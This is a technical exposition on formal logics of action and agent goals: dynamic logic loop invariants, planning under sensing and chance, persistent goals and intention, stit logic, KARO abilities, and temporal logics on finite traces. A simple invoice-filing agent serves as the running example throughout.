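Finding the invariant takes some thought, because a condition can be true throughout the run and still not satisfy the rule. For example, *f* ≤ 3 is true in all four states of the run. But the rule requires a pass to preserve the condition from every state in which it is true, and filing from (1, 3) leads to (0, 4), where it is false. The agent never reaches (1, 3), but proving that requires a stronger condition, such as *u* + *f* = 3. The condition "true" is an invariant of every loop, but it proves nothing beyond the exit test. An invariant can also include frame conditions. If filing doesn't change the 40 older documents, then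 *a* = 40 remains true after every pass, including the last.

A variant can be something other than the obvious count. Suppose each pass is a single action, and the agent has to look at an invoice before filing it. Half the passes then leave *u* unchanged, so *u* alone doesn't show the progress made on those passes. Let *l* be 1 if the agent has looked at the next invoice and 0 otherwise. The quantity 2*u* − *l* starts at 6 and falls by 1 with every look and every filing, so the loop ends after six passes.

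If new invoices keep arriving, *u* can rise, and neither the variant nor the invariant works. The usual fix is to list the three invoices at the start and count only the unfiled ones on that list.

One can also prove that a loop may run for ever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an axiom for Streett's operator Δ that does this:

[α∗](A → ⟨α⟩A) → (A → Δα)

If A is true now, and from every reachable state where A is true some pass leads to a state where A is still true, then the loop can run forever. For the agent that retries rejected documents, A can be *u* = 3, since a rejected attempt leaves *u* at 3. Streett conjectured that this axiom and Δα → ⟨α⟩Δα were the only ones that had to be added to PDL to cover Δ, and Sakalauskaite and Valiev proved it in 1990.

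### A tree of unknown thickness

A program can read *u* from memory, but a robot must learn about the world through sensors, and it may not know at the start how much work there is. Levesque (1996), in *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, treated plans as small programs for such a robot. The planning task is to find a program that the robot knows, before running it, will end with the goal true.

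The usual example is felling a tree, which Belle's *Analyzing Generalized Planning Under Nondeterminism* describes in detail. Each chop removes one unit of thickness. The robot doesn't know how thick the tree is, and its only sensor reads "up" while the tree is standing and "down" once it has fallen. A plan of three chops fells a tree of thickness three but leaves a tree of thickness four standing. The loop "repeat (chop; sense) until the sensor reads 'down'" works for both. In dynamic logic, "repeat α until *g*" is written α;(¬*g*?;α)∗;*g*?. The loop runs α once before first testing *g*, so the tree has to be at least one unit thick.

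Levesque defines a plan as correct if it reaches its stopping point with the goal true from every starting situation the robot considers possible. The tree's thickness is a loop variant, meaning that it decreases with each pass, and a tree of thickness *n* falls after *n* passes. If the robot knows no upper limit on the thickness, no fixed number of passes is enough for every tree, although every run ends. In Belle's version, the robot knows that the thickness is between 1 and 10. A plan of ten chops in a row would still be incorrect, because the robot can chop only while some thickness is left and would get stuck on any tree thinner than 10.

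Sensing also changes what the robot knows. When the sensor reads "down", the robot can rule out every possibility in which the tree is standing, so when the loop exits, the goal is true and the robot knows it. Levesque used the definition to check variants of a small plan in which sensing actions were superfluous or missing. *Planning with Loops* (Levesque, 2005) later proposed generating looping plans first and verifying them separately.

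Belle points out that the same loop clears a table with an unknown number of objects, and it would also empty an inbox of unknown size.

### Chance and a budget

Levesque's definition assumes that every chop works, but Belle considers a chop that does nothing with probability 0.1. If actions can fail, a direct extension of Levesque's definition requires only that some run end with the goal true, which is the same weakness the diamond has. Belle therefore defines success and termination separately. A plan succeeds if it is partially correct, and it terminates if every unfinished run could still finish.

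The tree loop meets both conditions even with the unreliable chop. But Belle's termination condition is weak. It allows an endless series of failed chops, because a successful chop remains possible at every point. Planning researchers call this kind of retrying plan *strong cyclic* and rely on fairness to exclude the endless run.

Suppose each attempt to file succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and otherwise changes nothing. Neither outcome breaks the invariant *u* + *f* = 3. *u* is no longer a variant, because a failed attempt leaves it unchanged, but it falls by 0.8 per attempt on average. If a quantity cannot go below zero and falls on average by at least some fixed amount per pass, the loop ends with probability 1. Dividing the starting value by that amount gives an upper bound on the average number of passes. Here the bound is 3 / 0.8 = 3.75 attempts, which is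 also the exact average, since each of the three invoices takes 1.25 attempts on average.

The agent finishes within four attempts if at most one fails, which has probability 0.8⁴ + 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.819.

| Attempts allowed | Probability that all three invoices are filed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 |
| 4 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.942 |
| 6 | 0.983 |
| 7 | 0.995 |

No finite number of attempts makes success certain, and real agents have limits on time and money. Let *b* be the number of attempts left. The capped loop is:

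while not (*u* = 0 ∨ *b* = 0) do (attempt; *b* := *b* − 1)

Now *b* is a variant, so the loop ends whatever the filing system does. At the exit, *u* = 0 ∨ *b* = 0 holds, and the invariant then implies *f* = 3 ∨ *b* = 0. A capped loop therefore guarantees only that the task is done or the budget has run out. With a budget of four, an agent that reports success whenever its loop ends is wrong in 18% of runs.

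The report should depend on *u* rather than *b*, because both can be zero at once. With a budget of four, the agent uses all its attempts in 49% of runs, but in most of those (31% of all runs) the last attempt files the third invoice.

These figures assume that failures are independent. Belle gives an example in which they aren't. A robot believes that the tree in front of it is wooden with thickness one (probability 0.4), wooden with thickness two (0.4), or metal (0.2). Chopping always works on wood and never affects metal, so the loop succeeds with probability 0.8, and allowing more chops doesn't help. If the tree is still standing after two chops, it must be metal, but the loop doesn't test for that, so the robot keeps chopping. Belle allows for such cases with a weaker criterion, under which the robot's degree of belief in success only has to reach some threshold.

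A damaged invoice that the system always refuses is like the metal tree. The agent could stop and report the problem after three refusals of the same document. An undamaged document would trigger this with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%.

### When the exit test is wrong

The test *g*? in dynamic logic is never wrong, but an agent has to rely on a check, such as a sensor reading, a search of the inbox, or a language model's judgement that the work looks finished. Let *p* stand for "the check passes". The agent's actual loop is "while not *p* do α", which guarantees *p* by the exit-test theorem. Whether *g* is also true depends on the check and can't be proved from the loop alone.

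Suppose the agent checks a page that lists unread invoices, and opening an invoice marks it as read. After the agent has opened all three, the page is empty and the check passes, with *u* = 3 and *f* = 0. The theorem's guarantee holds even though the agent hasn't filed any of the invoices.

Checks can also err at random, and repeating a check in a loop makes at least one error more likely. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of the time, and the agent runs it ten times before the work is done. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of the ten checks wrongly passes is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599, so the loop ends early in about 40% of runs. If the agent always reports success when its loop ends, its reports in those runs are false. With 14 checks, more than half the runs end early. To keep early exits over ten checks down to 5%, each check can wrongly pass only about 0.5% of the time.

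Requiring the check to pass twice in a row greatly reduces early endings if the errors are independent. The chance of two wrong passes is 0.05² = 0.0025, so over ten rounds the loop ends early in about 2.5% of runs. But a check may make the same mistake every time it sees the same inbox. If it always misreads 5% of inboxes and reads the rest correctly, the loop ends early in only 5% of runs, though repeating the check prevents none of these early endings. A second check is therefore more useful if it is unlikely to go wrong for the same reason as the first.

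An agent can also check less often. If it knows there are three invoices to file, it can safely skip every check before the third filing, because the work can't be done yet and any check that passes would be wrong.

Belle's analysis assumes exact sensors, but a footnote sketches a noisy one that reads "down" with probability 0.8 if the tree has fallen and 0.1 if it is still standing. For a tree of thickness ten, the robot takes up to nine readings while the tree stands, so it stops too early with probability 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%.

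With a noisy sensor, the robot has to adjust the probabilities of the possibilities that disagree with a reading instead of discarding them. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to every thickness from 1 to 10, makes one reliable chop and gets a reading of "down". The probability that the tree has fallen and the sensor reads "down" is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability that the tree is standing and the sensor reads "down" is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probability that the tree has fallen, given the reading, is therefore 0.08 / 0.17, or 47%. The simple loop stops here, although the tree is more likely than not to be standing. A second, independent "down" would raise the probability that it has fallen to 88%. A better exit test would compare this probability with a threshold, which depends on how much worse it is to walk away from a standing tree than to take another reading.

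### Verbs as programs

Vendler's activities resemble loops without an exit test, while his accomplishments resemble loops with one, and some semanticists have used dynamic logic to define them. Pustejovsky, in *The Role of Event-Based Representations and Reasoning in Language*, starts from states and simple transitions. In a simple transition, one step of a program makes a true condition false. A process, such as running, repeats transitions that all change the same attribute, here the runner's position. An accomplishment is a process that continues while some condition is true, until one last step makes it false. When someone pushes a door closed, for example, the condition "the door is not closed" stays true until the last push. Pustejovsky also distinguishes tests that apply before, during and after a program. For filing three invoices, these could be *u* = 3, *u* > 0 and *u* = 0, where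 *u* is the number of unfiled invoices.

A process corresponds to α;α∗ (one or more passes of α) rather than α∗, because α∗ also allows zero passes, and an agent that has done nothing has not worked on the inbox.

Naumann, in *A Dynamic Temporal Logic of Events, Intervals and States for Nominalization*, draws the distinction by asking when the result of an event becomes true. The result of eating an apple is that the apple is gone, which is false until the very end. The result of running is that the runner has covered some distance, which is true at every point after the start. Fernando, in *A Finite-State Approach to Event Semantics*, likens Naumann's two cases to patterns of 0s and 1s. Running fits 01⁺, one 0 followed by one or more 1s, and eating an apple fits 0⁺1, one or more 0s followed by a single 1. Fernando's own classification uses 0⁺1 for achievements, such as winning, and marks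 the middle of an accomplishment with a separate symbol. On Naumann's test, the run of three filings fits both 01⁺ and 0⁺1, depending on the description:

| State | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "has filed invoices" (*f* ≥ 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "has filed the three invoices" (*f* = 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

PDL represents a program only as a set of pairs of first and last states, so it can't distinguish the two rows, which both go from 0 to 1. Naumann therefore keeps the states in between, and adds events as separate objects so that phrases like "the performing of the song" can refer to them.

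If a while loop makes at least one pass, the agent's tests of *g* produce the pattern 0⁺1, because every pass starts with *g* false and the loop ends with *g* true. Within a pass, *g* can briefly be true. For example, suppose *g* means that the inbox is empty, and each pass files an invoice and then fetches the next one from a queue. Then *g* is true between the filing and the fetching.

The agent that only looks is an awkward case for Pustejovsky's definition. Three looks change neither *u* nor *f*, so they don't form a process, though it seems true that the agent worked on the inbox. Naumann mentions the similar case of running around a park, which can end where it began, and answers that the runner has still covered a path. One could likewise count looks, but although that count rises with every pass, the filing gets no closer to completion.

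Naumann's two patterns describe only completed events. If the agent crashes in (1, 2), the second row of the table reads 0, 0, 0, which fits neither pattern, even though the agent was filing the three invoices. The loop notation offers a way to cover this case. The iteration (*u* > 0?;file)∗ leads from (3, 0) to (1, 2), but the full loop doesn't, because its closing test fails there. The iteration can therefore stand for "was filing" and the full loop for "filed". An agent that has deleted an invoice correctly doesn't count as filing, since no number of filings leads from (3, 0) to (2, 0).

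## Goals an agent holds, satisfies and drops

The program "file; file; file" contains no description of its intended result. If the filing system rejects one invoice and leaves it in the inbox, the program still finishes, with two invoices filed, and nothing in it triggers a fourth attempt. An agent that holds a goal stores a description of the result, which it can compare with its beliefs to decide what to do next. A *belief* here is information the agent acts on, such as a stored value for *u*, and it can be false.

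Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, define a goal as a mental attitude that represents the courses of events an agent prefers and "has chosen to put effort into bringing about". A specification can describe the same result as a goal without being one. For example, an auditor's note that *f* must be 3 is a specification, but the same formula is a goal when the agent holds it in its own memory and uses it to pick plans.

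### Doing and being

Some goals require the agent to do something, while others only require something to be true. The count *f* covers only the invoices that the agent files itself, so the state *f* = 3 implies that the agent did the work. Let *p* be "the archive holds all three invoices". If a colleague files them, *p* becomes true but *f* stays at 0.

A goal to do something differs from a plan because several plans can fulfil the same goal. For example, eight different plans fulfil the goal "file or delete each invoice". Van Riemsdijk and colleagues distinguish perform goals, which are about actions, from the other common types of goal, which are about states.

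| Type of goal | What it requires | Example | When the agent drops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perform | carrying out actions | go through the filing routine | when a plan for it has run to completion |
| Achievement | reaching a state | the archive holds all three invoices | when it believes the state reached or out of reach |
| Query | having a piece of information | know whether an invoice is a duplicate | when it believes either answer |
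| Maintenance | keeping a condition true | keep the inbox empty | never, unless the goal includes an end condition |

A query goal is an achievement goal about the agent's own beliefs, so its definition requires an answer but not a correct one. An agent that wrongly concludes that an invoice is a duplicate has still satisfied its query goal.

### After the plan ends

Most agent programming languages implement at least part of the life cycle that van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe. When an agent adopts a goal, the goal starts out *suspended*. After activating it, the agent generates a plan and executes it step by step. The agent can suspend the goal again if something more urgent comes up, and may eventually drop it. Conditions attached to the goal control these changes, and the agent tests them against its beliefs.

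Suppose the goal is *p* and the plan is to attempt three filings. The system rejects the second attempt, so the plan ends in (1, 2). The agent believes *p* is still false, so it has no reason to drop the goal, and by default it generates another plan, here a single filing. It does the same if a plan gets stuck halfway. The agent can keep trying new plans only because the goal describes a state. If it had a perform goal and a rejection didn't count as an error, it would have stopped in (1, 2), because a perform goal succeeds when a plan for it runs to completion.

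Perform goals can also last too long, because in the basic definition they have no failure condition. If a colleague has already emptied the inbox, every plan to file an invoice gets stuck, and the agent endlessly discards one plan and makes another.

The programmer gives an achievement goal a success condition and sometimes a failure condition. For the invoices, the failure condition could be that the system has refused the same document three times. The goal has two versions, which differ in when the agent tests these conditions. Suppose the plan is to open the archive, file three invoices and close the archive. If the agent tests during the plan, it drops the goal and the rest of the plan after the third filing, and the archive stays open. If it tests only after the plan ends, it closes the archive, but it also carries out any steps that have become pointless.

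In this scheme, a dropped goal disappears from the agent's list whether the agent succeeded or gave up. *Relating Goal and Commitment Semantics*, by Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, uses separate final states for goals that are satisfied, failed or terminated, where "terminated" means the agent abandoned the goal. A goal is satisfied only if its success condition becomes true before its failure condition does. If the failure condition is a five o'clock deadline, an agent that files the last invoice at ten past five has failed, even though *p* is true.

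### Persistent goals

The drop conditions determine how committed an agent is. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, built a theory of intention on one particular set of them. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definitions. With the agent's name left out, an agent has a *persistent goal* that *p*, written P-GOAL(*p*), if three clauses are true:

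1. CHOOSE(LATER *p*)
2. BEL(¬*p*)
3. BEFORE(BEL(*p*) ∨ BEL(NEVER *p*), ¬CHOOSE(LATER *p*))

LATER *p* means that *p* is false now and true at some later time, and NEVER *p* means that *p* is false now and always will be. Clause 1 requires the agent to want *p* to become true, and clause 2 requires it to believe that *p* isn't true yet. Clause 3 is the commitment, under which the agent can't stop wanting *p* until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be. It can't drop the goal just because it is bored or finds a more attractive task.

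Clause 3 limits when the agent may stop. The meanings of BEL and CHOOSE imply that it must stop once it believes *p*. Both operators refer to timelines, which are complete courses of events. BEL(A) is true if A is true on every timeline compatible with the agent's beliefs, and CHOOSE(A) is true if A is true on every timeline compatible with its choices. Cohen and Levesque require the chosen timelines to be among those the agent believes possible. If the agent believes *p*, then *p* is true now on all the chosen timelines, but LATER *p* requires *p* to be false now on all of them. Since there is always at least one chosen timeline, the agent can't both believe *p* and have the persistent goal. If it keeps working once it believes *p*, it is pursuing some other goal.

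The definitions of intention take the semicolon and the test from dynamic logic. HAPPENS(α) means that the agent does α next, and DONE(α) that it has just done α. These operators are neither boxes nor diamonds. A timeline has only one continuation, so HAPPENS(file; *p*?) means that the agent files next and *p* is then true, without reference to other possible outcomes. Uncertainty about outcomes comes in through BEL, which covers many timelines. There is one definition for intending an action α and one for intending that *p*:

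INTEND₁(α) = P-GOAL(DONE(BEL(HAPPENS(α))?; α))

INTEND₂(*p*) = P-GOAL(∃*e* DONE((BEL(∃*e*′ HAPPENS(*e*′; *p*?)) ∧ ¬CHOOSE(¬HAPPENS(*e*; *p*?)))?; *e*; *p*?))

An agent intends an action if it is committed to having done it right after believing that it was about to do it. An agent intends that *p* if it is committed to having done something, *e*, that ended with *p* true. Just before doing *e*, the agent must have believed that it was about to do something that would end with *p* true, and it must not have ruled out that *e* would end that way.

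If the manager withdraws the request to file the invoices, clause 3 still requires the agent to carry on, because it believes neither that the invoices are in the archive nor that they never will be. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call this kind of commitment fanatical. Cohen and Levesque also allow *relativized* commitments, which depend on another belief or goal, such as the belief that the manager still wants the invoices filed.

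Rao and Georgeff's formula for a "single-minded" agent is very close to Cohen and Levesque's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009), but the two differ when the agent is in doubt. Cohen and Levesque's agent must believe that *p* will never be true before it gives up, whereas a single-minded agent may give up as soon as it no longer believes that *p* is possible. For example, after the system refuses the same document three times, an agent might be unsure whether the system will ever accept it. Only the single-minded agent may then drop the goal.

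### Three ways for belief and fact to come apart

If the agent again takes an empty list of unread invoices as proof that *p* is true, its persistent goal ends at once, with *u* = 3. Every drop condition so far has this weakness, because an agent can test only what it believes. Telang and colleagues describe the conditions in their life-cycle rules as objective facts, but the rule they write out marks a goal as satisfied when the agent believes that the success condition is true. The goal then stays satisfied permanently, so an agent that notices its mistake needs a new goal. In *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, an agent that has wrongly dropped a goal as impossible may readopt it when it discovers the mistake.

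Suppose a colleague files the invoices without the agent knowing. *p* is now true, but the agent keeps its persistent goal until it finds out. For Telang and colleagues the goal is then satisfied, since success depends on the conditions and not on who brought them about. The intention that *p* is different because it requires the agent to have done something itself, but its definition is too easy to meet. Once the agent knows that the archive holds the invoices, it can look at the archive again, expecting *p* to be true afterwards. Looking fulfills the intention, because the agent has done something that ended with *p* true, as it expected. Requiring *p* to be false before *e* would exclude this.

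In the third case, the agent runs a command that it believes will move the invoices to a spam folder, and the command files them instead. The agent's action ended with *p* true, but the agent had ruled out this outcome, so the definition correctly excludes the accident.

Whether the agent brought *p* about is the subject of *stit* logic, whose name comes from "sees to it that". The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes its models as trees of moments that branch toward the future. A path through the whole tree is a *history*. At each moment, an agent's options divide the histories through that moment into groups called *choice cells*. By acting, the agent selects a cell, but it usually can't select a single history, because other people and chance also affect what happens. There are two main operators:

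- The *Chellas stit* is true of A if A is true on every history in the cell the agent selects.
- The *deliberative stit* also requires A to be false on at least one history through that moment, so that A wasn't inevitable.

Suppose one invoice is left to file, the agent can either file it or look, and A is "the archive will hold all three invoices a minute from now". If filing always works and nobody else will file the invoice, an agent that files it sees to it that A in both senses. If a colleague might file it, and does so while the agent looks, the agent doesn't see to it that A in either sense, because A is false on other histories in the same cell.

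If the colleague is certain to file the invoice whenever the agent doesn't, A is inevitable. The agent then sees to it that A under the Chellas stit, even if it only looks, but not under the deliberative stit, even if it files the invoice itself. The second result is understandable because the agent made no difference to whether the archive would hold the invoice. It did affect who filed it, and it does see to it that *f* = 3.

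Stit, like the box of dynamic logic, also requires a guarantee of success. If the system sometimes rejects documents, the cell for filing contains a history on which the attempt fails, so even an agent whose attempt succeeds hasn't seen to it that the archive holds the invoice. Neither operator refers to beliefs, so neither distinguishes an accident from a deliberate act.

The table compares the three cases with an ordinary success. It assumes that the agent's commands always work and that the agent has not yet checked the archive after the colleague's filing or the accident. The last column uses INTEND₂.

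| What happened | *p* is true | Agent believes *p* | Agent saw to it that *p* (deliberative stit) | Agent fulfilled its intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent files the invoices as planned | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent misreads the inbox | no | yes | no | no |
| Colleague files the invoices | yes | no | no | no |
| Agent files them by accident | yes | no | yes | no |

The first of these columns is enough for a company that only needs its invoices in the archive, but a company that pays the agent per invoice also needs to know who filed them.

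### Singh's objections

In 1992 Munindar Singh published the best-known criticism of the persistent-goal theory. His first target was a theorem by which persistent goals come true under certain conditions. The argument runs as follows:

1. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps a persistent goal for ever.
2. By clause 3, the agent drops the goal only after coming to believe that *p* is true or that it never will be.
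3. Suppose the agent never comes to believe that *p* is impossible. Then at some point it believes *p*.
4. Suppose also that the agent is *competent* about *p*, meaning that whenever it believes *p*, *p* is true. Then *p* is true at that point.

None of the steps requires the agent to do anything. If it only looks at the inbox, never comes to believe *p* impossible and is never wrong about *p*, the theorem still implies that the invoices will reach the archive. Creel and colleagues respond by adding an assumption, *no infinite deferral*, which says that an agent with a persistent goal must eventually form an intention that includes a plan it believes it is about to carry out successfully, unless it comes to believe the goal impossible. If that belief about the plan is correct, *p* comes true because the agent acts. This removes the absurdity, but a designer has to make the assumption true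 of a particular agent, much as fairness had to be true of the filing system.

Singh also showed that if intentions are defined as persistent goals, an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. Once the agent has filed an invoice on purpose, "I have just filed, having believed I was about to" is true. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal is currently false, so it can't intend to file again straight away. If it forms a separate intention for each of three filings, only the first is intentional. Looking at the inbox between filings would avoid the problem, because filing would no longer be the last thing the agent did. But whether a filing is intentional shouldn't depend on whether the agent looked at the inbox first.

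Creel and colleagues reply that people intend actions for their outcomes. A lumberjack wants each chop to make a deeper cut than the last, so no two chops have the same intended outcome. They therefore redefine intending an action as a commitment to having done it with some expected result. The three filings leave one, two and three invoices in the archive, so their results differ. The new definition also covers a retry, because the expected result is still missing after a rejected attempt and the agent can intend the same action for the same result.

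Singh's third objection concerns agents with several intentions at once. To fulfil an intention to do "file; file; file", the agent must believe at the start that its next three actions will be these filings. If it answers a message after filing the first invoice, it hasn't fulfilled the intention, even if it files the other two afterwards. It would have to know in advance exactly how the two tasks will interleave. Creel and colleagues answer by distinguishing weak from strong intentions. A *weak* intention that *p* commits the agent only to having done something that ends with *p* true, with no plan required. A *strong* intention also requires a definite sequence of actions that the agent believes it is about to carry out and that will end with *p* true.

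Both halves of this answer have drawbacks. The weak intention no longer refers to what the agent believed beforehand, so the agent in the spam-folder case fulfils it by accident. The strong intention requires one particular sequence that the agent believes will work. The robot facing a tree of unknown thickness knows that its loop will fell the tree but not how many chops that takes, so it has no such sequence until it works out how much of the tree is left. Cohen and Levesque's own definition is more lenient because the agent need only believe that some sequence or other will work.

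Creel and colleagues acknowledge that their version keeps another defect, *logical omniscience*. In this kind of logic, an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. An agent that believes *u* = 0 and *u* + *f* = 3 automatically believes *f* = 3. Unlike a real agent, it can't have all the evidence that its work is done and fail to draw the conclusion. Creel (2005), in a thesis also called *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, notes that the theory was meant as a specification for designing agents, not as a logic for them to reason in. That makes the defect less serious, but a designer still can't use the theory to describe an agent that overlooks a consequence of its beliefs.

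### Ability, opportunity and result

A persistent goal requires that the agent not believe *p* impossible, but not that the agent be able to bring *p* about. *Formalising Abilities and Opportunities of Agents*, by van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer, addresses this gap with the KARO framework (knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities), which is built on dynamic logic. *Ability* covers the agent's internal physical, mental and moral capacities, while *opportunity* is external and often means that nothing is in the way. An agent that can't read scanned documents lacks the ability to file them, while an agent that can read them lacks the opportunity during a power cut.

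The language has a formula for each notion, with *i* for the agent:

- **A***ᵢ*α: agent *i* has the ability to do α.
- ⟨do*ᵢ*(α)⟩A: agent *i* has the opportunity to do α, and A will be true as a result.
- [do*ᵢ*(α)]A: if agent *i* has the opportunity to do α, A will be true as a result.
- **K***ᵢ*A: agent *i* knows that A.

Basic actions are deterministic in this framework, so the diamond expresses a guarantee. If the agent has no opportunity for an action, the action has no outcome state. This makes ability for a sequence hard to define, because if the agent has no opportunity for the first step, there is no ordinary state in which to evaluate its ability to do the second. Van Linder and colleagues give two alternative definitions.

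An agent has the *practical possibility* of bringing about A by doing α if it has the ability and the opportunity, and α results in A:

**A***ᵢ*α ∧ ⟨do*ᵢ*(α)⟩A

An agent *can* bring about A by doing α if it has the practical possibility of doing so and knows that it does, which puts **K***ᵢ* in front of the whole formula. Suppose the archive has two entrances and only one is unlocked. The agent has the practical possibility of filing through the unlocked one, but it can't do so in this sense if it doesn't know which one that is. The robot with the axe knows that its loop works for every thickness it considers possible, so it can fell the tree if it also knows that it is able to chop.

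Later versions of the framework also define goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A is a goal if it is desirable, not yet true and *realizable*, which means that the agent has the practical possibility of bringing it about through some sequence of basic actions. This definition depends on facts, whereas Cohen and Levesque's depends on the agent's beliefs. As soon as a colleague files the invoices, *p* stops being a goal, whether or not the agent has noticed. If one invoice is a damaged document that the system will always reject, *p* was never a goal. An agent can't use this definition to decide when to stop, because it would have to know the facts, but an auditor could use it to judge which of the agent's efforts were worthwhile.

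### Two invoices out of three

In all these definitions a goal is either satisfied or not. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022) point out in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* that this gives an agent too little information to choose between goals. An agent with two unfinished tasks and an hour left can choose better if it knows which is nearly done, or whether a short extension would let it finish both.

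In 2010 van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith proposed defining partial satisfaction by a progress measure and a minimum value at which the agent considers the goal completely satisfied. For the invoices, the measure could be *f* and the minimum 3. If the minimum were 2, the agent would count the goal as satisfied in (1, 2) and could drop it with one invoice still in the inbox. The proposal didn't include a way to compute progress, but Harland and colleagues supply one based on the resources an agent's plans use and the effects they have. Resources and effects can give different estimates. If the agent expects to need four attempts, has made three and has filed one invoice, it is three quarters done by attempts and one third done by invoices filed.

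Resource estimates also help with maintenance goals. For example, a Mars rover has to keep enough charge to get back to base. If it estimates how much its two current experiments will use, it can predict that finishing both would leave too little charge while finishing one would not, and suspend the other in time.

The same progress toward a goal can have different value. If each invoice gets its supplier paid, filing two of the three invoices is worth two thirds as much as filing them all. But if the invoices support a single tax claim that the authority accepts only when it is complete, filing two is worth nothing.

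| Invoices filed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Value if each invoice counts separately | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Value if only the full set counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that always continues with the goal closest to completion does well in the last row if it can finish, because the third filing is worth more than everything before it. But *f* doesn't show whether the agent can finish. *f* is 2 both in (1, 2), where one more filing completes the task, and in (0, 2), where the agent has deleted the last invoice and can never reach 3. The highest value *f* can still reach is *u* + *f*, which is 3 in the first state and 2 in the second.

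## Specifying the whole course of a task that ends

Suppose a new rule requires the manager to approve each invoice before the agent files it. A run that skips an approval doesn't count as completed, even if it ends with all three invoices in the archive. Like "Look at each invoice before filing it", this rule needs a condition on the whole run. Recording the number of approvals in the state wouldn't be enough, since an agent could file first and ask for approval afterwards.

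The agent can also take a fourth action, "approve", in which it sends an invoice to the manager and gets the approval back. When there are several invoices, approve₁ and file₁ apply to the first, approve₂ and file₂ apply to the second, and so on. Each step of a trace now records exactly one action and any facts about the inbox that are true right after that action.

### Formulas about a finite trace

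In *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, Smith and Vardi (2021) date the origins of the usual language for such conditions to 1957, when Arthur Prior devised a logic of tenses for philosophical problems. Amir Pnueli adapted it to programs in 1977 as *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which describes endless traces. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) examined what happens to LTL when traces end, and called this version LTLf.

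Number the steps of a trace from 0 to *last*. Besides facts, "not" and "and", LTLf has two operators:

- ○A ("next A") is true at step *i* if there is a step *i* + 1 and A is true there.
- A U B ("A until B") is true at step *i* if B is true at some step *j* from *i* to *last*, and A is true at every step from *i* up to but not including *j*.

A trace satisfies a formula that is true at step 0. Everything else is an abbreviation:

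- ◇A ("eventually A") is short for true U A.
- □A ("always A") is short for ¬◇¬A, so A is true at every remaining step.
- A W B ("A weakly until B") is short for (A U B) ∨ □A. B may never happen, as long as A stays true to the end.
- Last is short for ¬○true, which is true only at the last step.

For a single invoice, "approve it before filing it, and end with it filed" becomes:

(¬file W approve) ∧ ◇file

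The first half forbids filing before approval, and the second requires a filing. The full task is a conjunction of three such formulas, one for each invoice.

A formula can mean something different on a finite trace than on an infinite one. On an infinite trace, □◇A means that A is true infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace it means only that A is true at the last step, since there is no later step at which A could be true. On a finite trace, ◇□A means the same thing.

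In *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali found a mistake of this kind in DECLARE, a language that describes business processes by constraints. DECLARE took its patterns from a catalogue written for infinite traces, and all but one still work on finite traces. The exception is "B never comes directly after A", written in the literature as □(A ≡ ○¬B). The operator ○ requires a next step, so the formula also forbids runs that end with A. If A is "file" and B is "look", no run could end with a filing. Replacing ○ with the *weak next* operator • fixes this, because •φ is true if φ is true at the next step or there is no next step.

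An LTLf formula is also evaluated on one run at a time. It can require that the agent had approval whenever it filed, but it can't express that filing was possible at a moment when the agent did something else. Dynamic logic can express this with its diamond operator.

### Patterns of steps

De Giacomo and Vardi also proposed a stronger logic, *linear dynamic logic on finite traces* (LDLf). It borrows the syntax of PDL, with a plus sign for choice, but its expressions describe stretches of a single trace instead of pairs of states. A condition such as "file" matches one step at which it is true, and "true" matches any step. Sequence, choice, iteration and test combine these as before. The formula ⟨ρ⟩A is true at a point in the trace if some stretch that starts there and matches ρ leads to a point where A is true, and [ρ]A is true if every such stretch does.

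It helps to allow a point just after the last step, as De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, do. They define *end* as [true]false. No point satisfies false, so *end* can be true only where no further step exists. The single-invoice task is then:

⟨(¬approve ∧ ¬file)∗; approve; (¬file)∗; file; true∗⟩*end*

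This describes the acceptable runs from left to right. The agent does anything except approve or file, then gets the approval, then does anything except file, then files, and after that may do anything.

LTLf could already express this task, but it can't express "the run has an even number of steps", which in LDLf is ⟨(true; true)∗⟩*end*. In runs where the agent only looks, all steps are alike, so whether an LTLf formula is true at a step depends only on how many steps remain. Once enough steps remain, adding more doesn't change the formula's truth value. This is clear for a single fact, and "not" and "and" preserve it. So does ○A, which has the value that A has one step later. A U B is true if B is true now, or if A is true now and A U B is true at the next step. Once the values of A and B have settled, A U B either has a fixed value or copies its value from the next step, so it settles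 too. But whether the number of steps is even never settles, because each extra look changes it.

Few companies need a run to have an even number of steps, but some may need something to happen at every second step. An agent that must save a backup at every second step, and may also save at others, has to satisfy ⟨(true; save)∗⟩*end*, which LTLf cannot express for the same reason. *Multi-Player Games with LDL Goals over Finite Traces* (Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge, 2020) gives the example of a file-sharing network whose manager wants one client to upload at the odd steps and the other at the even steps until their files are complete. LTLf can express some repeated patterns, such as "approve, file, approve, file" and so on, as long as no step can be both an approval and a filing.

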